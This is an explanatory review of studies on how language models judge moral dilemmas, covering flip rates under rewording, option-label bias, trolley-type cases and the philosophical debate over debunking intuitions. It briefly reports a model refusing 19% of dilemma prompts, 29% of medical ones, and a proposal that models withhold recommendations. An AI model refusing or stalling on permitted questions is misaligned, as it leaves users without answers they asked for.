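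In the ambiguous scenarios, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 had definite preferences and largely shared them, with correlations of at least 0.75 between any two. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on human preferences produced this agreement.

These models are long out of date. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 later models on 302 of the ambiguous scenarios and found their answers more decisive than those of the earlier models. For 19 models, the median likelihood of the rule-breaking action was below 0.5.

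### Shifts, flips and entropy

Sauter and Schirmer wanted to know how much a change in the situation moves a verdict. Their measure, the contextual preference shift, is the marginal action likelihood of the rule-breaking action *a\** after the change minus its likelihood before:

$$\text{CPS}(x) = \hat{p}(a^* \mid v(x)) - \hat{p}(a^* \mid x)$$

Here *v(x)* is the changed version of scenario *x*. In one scenario, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The changed version replaces the hostages with "your family".

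Suppose a model chooses to kill the leader in 12 of 60 samples (a likelihood of 0.20), and in 21 of 60 (0.35) when its family is at stake. The likelihood shifts by 0.15, but the verdict does not flip, because the model refuses to kill in most samples both times. If the count had instead risen from 27 to 33 (0.45 to 0.55), the shift would have been only 0.10, but the verdict would have flipped.

A shift of 0.15 in one scenario could be partly due to chance. If the 60 samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.08. Sauter and Schirmer averaged the shifts for each kind of change over at least 138 scenarios, which gives a much more precise estimate. Most of their models' average shifts were between 0.05 and 0.15.

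The flip rate is the share of cases in which a verdict changes when the wording, format or setting changes. For *N* cases, with *V* as the verdict and *x′* as the altered version,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[V(x'_i) \neq V(x_i)\right]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 if they match. Researchers define *V* in different ways. Sauter and Schirmer count a flip when the likelihood crosses 0.5. Oh and Demberg compare single answers. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, compare a single new answer with the most common of three earlier ones. Single answers contain more sampling noise than a likelihood based on 60 samples, so a flip rate of 10% in one study may mean something quite different from 10% in another.

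To estimate that noise, van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeat the unaltered question and compute normalised entropy,

$$\text{NE} = \frac{p_1 \log (1/p_1) + \dots + p_K \log (1/p_K)}{\log K}$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of samples that give verdict *k*, out of *K* possible verdicts. NE is 0 when all samples agree and 1 when they spread evenly over every verdict. With five possible verdicts and 15 samples, one dissenting answer gives a value of 0.15. On 200 dilemmas, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.157.

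### Option labels in the Moral Machine

In 2024 Kazuhiro Takemoto gave several language models computer-generated versions of the Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail. He labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2". He reported that most of the models, like people, preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer.

Oh and Demberg repeated Takemoto's experiment on 50,000 dilemmas with LLaMa2-7B-chat, a small open model from Meta, and got virtually the same result as Takemoto had for that model. When they changed only the option labels, to "(A)" and "(B)", almost every preference reversed, and the model nearly always picked (B) or gave no valid answer, regardless of who would die.

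A habit of picking one label, such as (B), can look like a moral preference unless each group appears equally often under each label. In these dilemmas, choosing Case 1 meant favouring the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favour the larger group 75% of the time. Swerving always had one label and driving straight on always had the other, so no amount of data could distinguish a preference for intervening from a preference for a label.

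On a balanced set of dilemmas, one version of the open model OLMo chose Case 2 in 99% of its answers. LLaMa3.1-70B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did have preferences, but these differed substantially from Takemoto's results on many of the dimensions he measured.

Oh and Demberg then gave four open models 16 versions of each dilemma, with changes such as reversed options, different separators between sections, or an instruction rewritten as a question. LLaMa2-7B gave the same answer to all 16 versions 0% of the time, Mistral-7B 0.01%, LLaMa3-8B 1.28% and LLaMa3.1-70B 12.61%. This test is demanding, since a model with an independent 10% chance of changing its original answer at each rewording would pass only 21% of the time. On average, LLaMa3.1-70B changed 16% of its answers across the rewordings with "Case" labels and 25% across those with letters.

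As a control, the models chose between killing people and sparing them, with no trade-off involved. LLaMa3.1-70B chose to spare them in 99% of answers with "Case" labels and 94% of answers with letter labels. Oh and Demberg conclude that the larger models understand the task but fail at moral reasoning.

The experiment doesn't quite show that, because when the considerations in a dilemma are nearly balanced, a slight bias toward a label can decide the answer even for a respondent who has weighed them well. LLaMa3.1-70B was also most stable on saving more lives and on saving humans over pets, where the difference between the options is large. The case is much stronger for LLaMa2-7B, because its letter bias often overrode even the choice between killing and sparing. Oh and Demberg tested the label changes only on open models, so their results don't show whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable.

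### Rewording everyday dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took less artificial material from the Reddit forum *Am I the Asshole?*, where people describe a personal conflict and ask others to judge them. They collected 2,939 posts from January to March 2025, a period they chose to reduce the chance that the posts were in the models' training data. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed.

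Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in 11 ways. Three were surface edits that removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail, or added one (such as the weather that day). Six added persuasion cues, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" or "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Two changed the point of view, by retelling the story about "the main person" or by keeping the first person and removing the forum's slang. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and judged that all preserved the core conflict.

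Four models then judged every version, giving 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. The table shows how often these differed from the original verdict.

| Model | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Point of view | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
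| All four | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

The noise floor is the share of original posts on which three identical runs did not all agree. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits change verdicts little more than rerunning the question would. But the flip rate measures something different, which is how often one new answer differs from the majority of three. If a model gives one verdict nine times in ten and a single alternative otherwise, three runs will fail to agree 27% of the time, while a fourth run will differ from their majority only 12% of the time. The noise floor is therefore too high for this comparison and may hide a small effect of surface edits. For GPT-4.1, the flip rate exceeds even this floor.

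They also sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which makes likely answers even more likely. A one-word answer with a probability of 80% at MoralChoice's temperature of 1 would have a probability of 97% at 0.4. At a temperature of 1, the same models would have given less consistent answers.

Rewriting a post flipped the verdict much more often in close cases, where the model's answers to the original post varied more. When the normalised entropy of those answers was 0.05, the predicted chance of a flip was 15 to 25%, depending on the model, and at 0.4 it was 35 to 55%. Verdicts that blamed no one or everyone flipped most, and verdicts that blamed the other party flipped least. Of all flips, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

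Among the persuasion cues, reporting that others disapproved increased verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, but self-defence also increased them, by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody, but all three blamed him when he ended the post by saying he had done nothing wrong.

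Rewriting the posts to test point of view changed clearly more verdicts than noise would, but it is uncertain how much of the effect comes from point of view. The posts were already in the first person, so the first-person rewrite mostly removed references to the forum and changed the final question to "Am I at fault?". That version flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. The researchers also adapted the evaluation instructions to each version, replacing the forum's abbreviations with answer labels such as "At_Fault". Oh and Demberg had shown that new labels alone can reverse a weaker model's answers. The meaning of the question may also have changed, because someone can be at fault without being an asshole.

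### Changing the answer format

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva next varied how they asked for the verdict, using 100 unaltered posts. Their standard prompt requested a verdict followed by an explanation. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions for an assistant, changed 22.5%. Moving the instructions flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's.

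Removing the instructions produced the largest change. The models received only the post and replied in free form, and another model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the replies into the same categories. The verdict differed in 55% of cases. The share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of replies gave no verdict. Models tended to offer sympathy and practical advice instead of a judgement, even though the posts ask for one.

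Sorting errors probably account for some of the 55%. In a check that deliberately included many ambiguous replies, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with one human rater on only 48% of replies and with the other on 56%. It labelled 40% of replies "no verdict", while the raters did so for 15 to 19%, so it may have missed some gently worded blame. It did much better at telling whether a reply implicated the narrator at all. The fall in blame is therefore probably real, though perhaps smaller than measured.

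Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that format matters more than wording. Their samples make the two hard to compare, because they chose the posts for the format test so that GPT-4.1's verdicts fell equally into four categories. Half of these posts had verdicts that blamed everyone or no one, the kinds that flip most easily. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, the most stable kind. Format would probably have changed fewer verdicts in an ordinary sample of posts. (Models that write a reasoning trace also changed their verdicts with the format.)

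The result still matters to anyone who uses benchmark scores to judge what a model will tell users. A model may often blame the narrator when a researcher demands a label, but reassure a user who pastes in the same story.

### Which changes should leave a verdict alone

Neither the order of the options nor a label such as "Case 2" or "(B)" has any bearing on who ought to die, so changing either should not affect a model's verdict.

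Other edits are harder to classify, including some that van Nuenen and Sachdeva count as surface noise. One removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, where these details could well matter. Some persuasion cues are also evidence. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" indicates a pattern of behaviour, and the disapproval of friends who know both people is at least weak testimony. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a changed verdict may be a reasonable response to such additions. "I don't think I did anything wrong here" adds much less evidence, though it could suggest that the narrator hasn't considered the other person's side.

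Sauter and Schirmer deliberately made changes that might matter morally: they replaced strangers with family, spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, or described the victims' suffering vividly. Ethicists disagree about whether someone may do more for family than for strangers, so a model that treats the two cases differently has taken a side, which is not necessarily a mistake. Vivid description is a more doubtful basis for changing a verdict. A phrase like "terrified screams" provides a reason if it shows that the suffering is worse than it seemed, but it only draws attention to the suffering if the reader already knew how bad it was.

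People respond to these changes too. In a survey of 132 people, Sauter and Schirmer found average shifts of 0.122 for family, 0.105 for vivid suffering and 0.083 for explicit benefits, whereas most of the models responded most strongly to explicit benefits. This comparison does not establish whether the people or the models are right to respond as they do.

For the same reason, a low flip rate is not always good. A model that answered "no one is at fault" to every post would have a flip rate of zero.

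## Which verdicts models give in ethical dilemmas

Language models give consequentialist verdicts in some kinds of dilemma and deontological verdicts in others. When a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, most models spare the larger one, and some do so more consistently than the public. When saving several people means killing someone directly, most of the models tested reject the killing. Nearly all of these results are for models from 2023 to 2025, and developers have since replaced many of them.

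### Driving dilemmas

Takemoto's first Moral Machine experiment covered four language models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended it to 52, including many versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Each model judged between 5,000 and 50,000 randomly generated accidents. The two groups at risk could differ in species, number, age, gender, fitness or social status. The scenarios also varied whether the victims were pedestrians or passengers, whether they were obeying the law, and whether the car had to swerve.

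The researchers estimated how much each attribute changes a group's chance of being spared. If only one group can survive, an effect of 0.6 for humans over pets means the humans survive in 80% of cases and the pets in 20%. An effect of 0 means no preference, and a negative effect means the opposite preference.

| Preference | People | GPT-4 | Most GPT-4o models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 | 0.9 |
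| The larger group | 0.6–0.7 | over 0.9 | 0.7 |
| People obeying the law | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | over 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fit people over unfit people | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

GPT-4 mostly had the same preferences as people, but its preferences were stronger than those of the public as a whole. It is not necessarily more one-sided than a typical person, because the human figures pool many people who disagree. For example, if 80% of people always saved the humans and 20% always saved the pets, the pooled effect would be 0.6, although each person's effect would be 1 or −1.

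Other preferences were the opposite of human ones. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured passengers over pedestrians (−0.4), less fit people over fitter ones (about −0.5) and people of lower social status over those of higher status (−0.3). GPT-4o models preferred the young only weakly (0.2, compared with 0.5 for people).

Larger open models tended to be closer to people, but newer versions did not consistently improve on older ones. The 001 version of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (−0.7), and the 002 version favoured pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). This reversal could come from a change in training or in how the model handles the format. bin Ahmad and Takemoto kept the "Case 1" and "Case 2" labels throughout, and Oh and Demberg later showed that other labels can reverse a small model's preferences.

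### Sacrificing one person to save five

In the driving dilemmas, the car kills somebody whichever way it goes, but in the footbridge case, nobody on the bridge is in danger until someone decides to push the man. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small and medium-sized models on 90 dilemmas, many of which involve this kind of direct harm. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to the more recent Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.5 9B.

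Four of the dilemmas involve sacrificing one life to save five: the switch, the footbridge, an overcrowded lifeboat from which someone must be thrown, and a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient for his organs. Even when instructed to put minimising human harm first, the models chose differently depending on how the victim would die. All ten threw the switch in over 90% of runs, but nine left the man on the footbridge in more than half of their runs. Compliance with the instruction fell sharply in the lifeboat and transplant cases.

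These models distinguish between the switch and the footbridge roughly as most people do. They neither follow a flat rule against killing, which would forbid throwing the switch, nor simply count lives. They may have learned the expected answers from philosophical discussions, a problem that Singh and colleagues acknowledge for trolley cases. The lifeboat and transplant cases only partly avoid this problem, since philosophers have written a great deal about those too.

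Singh and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that nine of the ten models have a deontological default. They base it on *morality chains*, which are lists of norms in order of priority. Their utility chain asks for the least harm to humans, then to animals, then to robots. Their dual-process chain also contains bans on direct personal harm, and for each kind of victim the ban comes before the aim of minimising total harm. A model's score on a chain is a weighted average,

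$$M = \frac{w_1M_1 + \dots + w_kM_k}{w_1 + \dots + w_k}$$

where *M<sub>i</sub>* is how well its choices satisfy norm *i* and the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* are larger for higher-priority norms. Without any chain in the prompt, nine models scored highest on the dual-process chain, and Llama 3.1 8B scored highest on the utility chain.

This inference is weak because some norms are easy to satisfy. A model that answers the switch case at random would satisfy the ban every time, because pulling a lever involves no direct personal harm, and on a simple count would choose the better outcome half the time. If the ban has a weight of 2 and the outcome norm a weight of 1, the model's dual-process score would be (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/3, or about 0.83, while its score on the outcome norm alone would be 0.5. It would therefore appear deontological despite having no preference. Singh and colleagues warn that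 scores on different chains are not comparable, partly for this reason. The four cases with the same trade are better evidence.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 19% of all prompts and 29% of the medical ones. The researchers scored each refusal as accepting the outcome of inaction, so some of this model's apparent adherence to rules came from not answering. The other nine models each refused less than 2.6% of prompts.

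Adding a chain to the prompt raised every model's average score by only 0.013 to 0.050. Depending on the model, 14 to 27% of scenario-chain combinations produced the wrong choice both with and without the chain in the prompt. Reluctance to cause harm cannot explain all of these failures. For example, Command-R 7B, told to put humans before robots, chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots, with the justification that the robots could later rescue people.

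### Breaking a rule for a better outcome

The ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios are less familiar than the trolley cases and cover many rules besides the one against killing. In November 2025, Sauter and Schirmer gave them to their 22 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning traces switched off in the models that had them. Nineteen of the 22 leaned towards keeping the rule, and newer releases from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI generally leaned further that way than older ones. Most models nearly always kept the rule in many scenarios and nearly always broke it in some others.

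The table gives the average marginal action likelihood of breaking the rule and how much that likelihood rose when the scenario stressed the benefits of doing so, described the suffering vividly, or put a family member or friend in danger.

| | Original scenario | Benefits | Suffering | Close ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.29 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| Anthropic | 0.34 | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.06 |
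| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.36 | +0.13 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Mistral-based models | 0.43 | +0.13 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Meta | 0.47 | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| People | 0.57 | +0.08 | +0.11 | +0.12 |

People were more willing than the models to break the rules. The averages in the table are not strictly comparable, since those for models come from 108 scenarios and those for people from 20. But the models also differed from people on the same 20 scenarios. Sauter and Schirmer classed the responses to each scenario, for people and for each model, as favouring breaking the rule, favouring keeping it, or divided. GPT-5.1 matched the human class in nine of the 20 scenarios, and GPT-4o-mini, which matched most often, did so in 13.

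Unlike most models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and close ties than to benefits. People responded most to close ties and least to benefits, but this order is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, running from 0.04 to 0.13 for benefits and from 0.05 to 0.19 for close ties. The participants were also mostly Europeans under 35 and were told to go with their gut feeling. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that this made them less receptive to arguments about outcomes.

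The wording may explain part of the models' response to benefits. In the hostage scenario, for example, the changed version adds that killing the gang's leader could prevent "further crimes by the gang", an extra benefit that a respondent who cares about outcomes has good reason to give some weight.

Across the 22 models, those that were strict about rules shifted their verdicts about as much as those that broke rules more often. For example, a model that broke the rule 20% of the time and one that broke it 40% of the time would both break it about 10 percentage points more often when the benefits were stressed. However, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors. GPT-5.1's average shifts were all between 0.04 and 0.05.

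The effect of stressing the benefits also depended on the rule at stake. On average, it made models 10 points more likely to choose killing but only 0.4 points more likely to choose cheating. In a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, some models went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it when told what harm it would prevent, while people shifted only moderately.

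In other scenarios, the changes affected people's choices more than the models'. A vivid account of a patient's agony made people more willing to assist in a death but had little effect on most models. In a scenario where a military order forbade soldiers to help civilians in danger, all three kinds of change shifted people's choices considerably but hardly affected the models'. Sauter and Schirmer attribute the first difference to safety training and the second to training models to follow instructions. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

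### Difficult choices and predictable answers

Psychologists distinguish three kinds of trade-off. A *tragic* trade-off is between two moral or "sacred" values, such as keeping a promise and preventing harm. A *taboo* trade-off is between a sacred value and a secular one, such as worker safety and profit. A *routine* trade-off is between two secular values, which usually include a shorter commute and a higher salary. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025) gave all three kinds to versions of GPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek, using material from an earlier study of people by Hanselmann and Tanner.

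*Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, reports that chatbots' ratings of how difficult trade-offs were resembled people's. The chatbots rated tragic and routine trade-offs as harder than taboo ones. Their choices varied in routine trade-offs but were almost always the same in tragic ones. They put human safety ahead of the environment, education and employment. Kidd, who calls the chatbots tested "now outdated", concludes that their ambivalence is purely superficial.

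Uniform choices alone do not show that a dilemma is easy. A person can agonise over closing a polluting factory and still decide to close it each time, because a choice can be hard when it means giving up something important. Asking one model many times is also more like asking one person repeatedly than like surveying many people.

Models' answers varied in routine trade-offs involving commutes and salaries but hardly varied in the tragic cases. If the models had called the tragic cases hard because the options were closely balanced, their answers should have varied there too. The difficulty ratings therefore did not reflect close decisions. A user who reads that a dilemma is very difficult could reasonably assume that the model might have decided the other way. Hubbard and colleagues recommend that models point out the moral ambiguity in such cases and give no recommendation. This would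 avoid that false impression but would also withhold the advice the user asked for.

### Which wrongs models take seriously

A fixed preference for safety is one example of how models weigh different kinds of wrongdoing. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, studied this weighting using moral foundations theory. The theory, which Haidt helped develop, sorts moral intuitions into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. American liberals tend to put care and fairness well ahead of loyalty, authority and sanctity, while conservatives value all five more equally.

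Kirgis asked 21 models, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, to rate from 0 to 4 how wrong the behaviour was in 116 one-sentence scenes. In a scene about care, a teenager chuckles at an amputee. In one about loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis compared the models with a sample of Americans from a 2015 study.

The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people did. But they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. For almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

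The last result is the most surprising, because larger open models were closer to people in the driving dilemmas. But the two studies measured different things. A larger model may resemble people more in the driving dilemmas because it handles complicated accident scenarios more reliably, and still have values that differ from the average American's. Kirgis cannot say which stage of training produced the difference. The loyalty gap may exist because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers reward.

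These are ratings of single acts, so they do not show what a model would do when loyalty and fairness conflict. They are consistent with the smaller effect of close ties on most models in Sauter and Schirmer's study, though loyalty to an employer may differ from loyalty to a brother.

### Why studies disagree about consequentialism

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) tested ChatGPT 4.0 and Claude Sonnet on 12 scenarios, including the footbridge case and one in which a hospital director could take his own son off a ventilator to save five other patients. Both models gave consequentialist verdicts in some scenarios and deontological verdicts in others, which challenges the common assumption that language models are utilitarian.

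Much of the disagreement between studies therefore comes from the choice of cases. GPT-4's preference for saving more lives looks strongly consequentialist in driving dilemmas, but those dilemmas, unlike the transplant case, rarely set the number of lives against a rule that most people find compelling. A researcher who used only one of these two kinds of case could judge the same model consequentialist or not, depending on which kind they chose.

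Scoring also affects which verdicts models appear to give. In Singh and colleagues' study, a model that refused to answer every question would count as choosing inaction, which usually looks deontological in sacrificial cases. Under the MoralChoice procedure, the same model would get a likelihood of 0.5 and look undecided. Even an actual choice to do nothing is ambiguous, because following a rule often means not acting. Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that models show a stronger omission bias than people, so some apparently deontological verdicts may reflect a preference for inaction.

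Verdicts also vary with the date of the experiment. In the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, most 2023 models were close to undecided, while most later ones favour the rule. Someone who cites an early result as evidence about language models in general may be describing a tendency that later training has removed.

The language of the question could be another source of disagreement. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes a "foreign language effect" in which people give more consequentialist verdicts in a second language, perhaps because it affects them less emotionally. This explanation does not easily apply to a model, which has no mother tongue in the same sense. A model's answers might still differ between languages because the texts it learned from differ. Sauter and Schirmer used only English prompts, so their results do not show whether the same models would be as strict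 about rules in Persian or Japanese.

### The same verdict with different motives

Even where models and people agree on a verdict, they may understand the case differently. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested this with a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, an outside authority or the press. Five models rated the doctor's moral character and four possible motives: duty, helping others, self-interest and hostility towards a colleague. Wu and Dreher compared these ratings with those from two groups of 125 and 742 people.

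Both people and models rated the doctor more favourably for reporting the fraud than for staying silent. The table shows the difference in average ratings on a six-point scale. The human figures come from the smaller group.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
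| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People rated the whistleblower as more dutiful than the doctor who stayed silent, but no more eager to help others and somewhat more hostile. Every model rated the whistleblower as more eager to help, and the difference in hostility was smaller in every model's ratings than in people's. Rescaling the models' ratings to match the human averages would not remove this disagreement, because models and people differ in which motives they associate with whistleblowing.

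Correlations can hide such differences. Llama 3.1 8B's average character ratings for the four versions of the story correlated at 0.92 with people's, but the model rated the doctor who went to the press (4.08) no higher than the one who stayed silent (4.09). A high correlation is easy to get with only four averages.

Wu and Dreher also found that people who saw more hostility in the doctor tended to judge the doctor's character more harshly. This link was weaker in four of the five models, but many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can make a link look weaker than it is. The respondents gave both ratings together, so the link does not show that anyone inferred a motive first and then based a verdict on it.

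If the difference is real, a model could agree with people about this doctor but disagree with them about a doctor who reports a colleague out of spite. The experiment did not test that second case directly, because it varied whom the doctor told and left respondents to infer the motive.

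## Arguments that an intuitive verdict is unreliable

Most studies of language models use people's verdicts as the standard of comparison. That standard is only as reliable as the verdicts, and some philosophers think a large class of them deserves little trust. Their usual example is the intuition that it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge.

Debunking arguments try to show that a belief lacks support because the process that produced it does not track the truth. Suppose someone reads 20 degrees on a thermometer and then learns that the needle is stuck. The room may well be at 20 degrees, but the reading is no longer a reason to think so. Similarly, a successful debunking argument about the footbridge case would show that the intuition against pushing the man is not evidence that pushing him is wrong, but it would not show that pushing him is right.

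Intuitions about cases are the best-known evidence against consequentialism, the theory that only consequences ultimately matter. If those intuitions were set aside, the footbridge case would no longer count as a counterexample.

### The evolved, emotional origin of deontological intuitions

In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Peter Singer points out that people lived in small groups for most of human evolution and could only hurt each other at close range, for example by hitting, pushing or strangling. He thinks humans developed immediate emotional responses to this kind of violence. Greene's *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008) gives a similar account and uses it to explain why the switch case provokes less aversion than the footbridge case.

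1. Deontological intuitions come from emotional responses that evolved to deal with close-range violence.
2. Consequentialist verdicts come from reasoning.
3. Therefore, deontological intuitions carry no weight, while consequentialist verdicts keep theirs.

The conclusion does not follow without another premise about what is wrong with such an origin. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, considers three candidates and rejects them all. (He allows that Singer and Greene may not have intended any of them as their main argument.)

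One argument is that emotions mislead people and reasoning does not. This premise needs defending, because many philosophers have thought that emotions help people recognise what matters. The brain-imaging evidence is also mixed on which verdicts involve emotion. In Greene's 2004 study, activity in the posterior cingulate, an area associated with emotion, predicted *consequentialist* answers to personal dilemmas. Greene suggests that the emotions behind deontological verdicts work like an alarm and those behind consequentialist ones like a currency. Berker replies that the only evidence for this contrast is how the cases feel to Greene.

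Another argument is that emotional responses are unreliable because they are heuristics, or mental shortcuts. Psychologists could use probability theory to show that people's shortcuts for judging probability lead to errors, but ethics has no agreed list of right answers to check against. Some shortcuts are also perfectly reliable, such as adding up a number's digits to see whether it is divisible by three. And people who give consequentialist verdicts do not work out every effect of an act, so they probably use shortcuts too.

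The last argument is that evolution shaped deontological intuitions for an environment that no longer exists. This leaves open where consequentialist intuitions came from, and evolution may have shaped those too.

### Whether evolution spares consequentialist intuitions

Singer claims that consequentialist intuitions do not seem to be a product of humanity's evolutionary past. Berker finds this hard to believe, since evolution presumably produced them too, directly or indirectly. Evolution also produced the capacity for mathematics and science, so an argument against every belief with an evolutionary history would undermine the science it relies on.

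In a more careful argument, Richard Joyce and Sharon Street claim that a false moral belief might still help people survive and reproduce, perhaps by making them cooperate, whereas a belief that a predator is nearby usually helps someone survive only if it is true. Joyce concludes that all moral judgements are unjustified. Street concludes that all value judgements would be unjustified if certain realist views were correct, roughly those on which values exist independently of what anyone values. This reasoning may not undermine mathematics and science, but it gives consequentialists no advantage over deontologists.

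Singer can exempt consequentialism only if the two kinds of intuition arose in relevantly different ways. The most promising difference is impartiality. Natural selection favours caring about oneself, one's relatives and one's allies, so it is hard to see how selection would directly produce the belief that a distant stranger's life matters as much as one's own child's. People who believe this may well have reasoned their way to it.

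That covers only part of consequentialism, though. Consequentialists generally also believe that suffering is bad, and evolution can easily explain that belief, because animals that didn't mind being injured would not have survived long. A consequentialist could keep the belief on the grounds that it is obviously true despite its origin, but then a deontologist could say the same about the belief that killing an innocent person is wrong.

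### Morally irrelevant factors

Berker thinks that Singer and Greene have a better argument, which concerns what deontological intuitions respond to. In a slightly more general form than his, it runs:

1. Deontological intuitions respond to a certain feature of a case.
2. That feature makes no moral difference.
3. Therefore, deontological intuitions respond to something that makes no moral difference.
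4. Therefore, deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, carry no weight.

The feature has been difficult to identify. Greene and his colleagues first proposed that a dilemma is "personal" if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group by some means other than redirecting an existing threat. Frances Kamm had already described a case that is a problem for this definition. Five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Someone can save them by pushing the turntable round, but it will then hit and kill a bystander. The definition counts this as personal harm, but Kamm thinks it is permissible. Greene later accepted that the definition was wrong.

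**The personal-force experiment.** In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues proposed a narrower feature, personal force. An agent uses personal force if their own muscles generate the force that directly hits the victim. Pushing someone by hand or with a pole involves personal force, but shooting them or opening a trapdoor under them does not.

Separate groups of people each judged one of four versions of the footbridge case. In each version, a man called Joe can stop the trolley by making a workman with a heavy backpack fall onto the track. Greene (2010) reports the approval rates in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a reply that he circulated as work in progress.

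| How Joe makes the workman fall | Personal force | People asked | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | Yes | 154 | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | Yes | 72 | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor, using a switch next to him | No | 160 | 59% |
| Opens a trapdoor, using a distant switch | No | 82 | 63% |

Neither touching the victim nor standing close to him made a significant difference, but personal force roughly halved approval. The result also held in a different story, where saving five swimmers requires lightening a speedboat by getting rid of a passenger who can't swim. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), people rated pushing him out by hand 2.28 on average, pushing him out with an oar 2.33, and accelerating so that he falls off the back 3.3.

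Some people may have rejected the push because they doubted that a body would stop a trolley. Greene and colleagues therefore asked participants how likely Joe's action was to turn out as described, better or worse, and adjusted for their answers. Berker had suggested that such doubts could explain the results, but Greene replied that the effect of personal force remained after the adjustment and that the doubts accounted for only about 10% of the difference between the ordinary switch and footbridge cases.

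Most people would agree that pushing a man to his death is no worse in itself than dropping him through a trapdoor. Berker accepts that harming someone by hand is morally no different from harming them from a distance. But he warns that the feature behind our intuitions may no longer seem morally irrelevant once we fully know what it is.

A second experiment by Greene and colleagues gives some support to this warning. In one version, Joe has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and he will knock a man off the bridge as he runs. In another, he must deliberately push the man out of his way. Both involve personal force, but people rated only the deliberate push as significantly less acceptable than the cases without personal force. They seemed to respond to a combination of force and intention, and many deontologists think intention matters morally.

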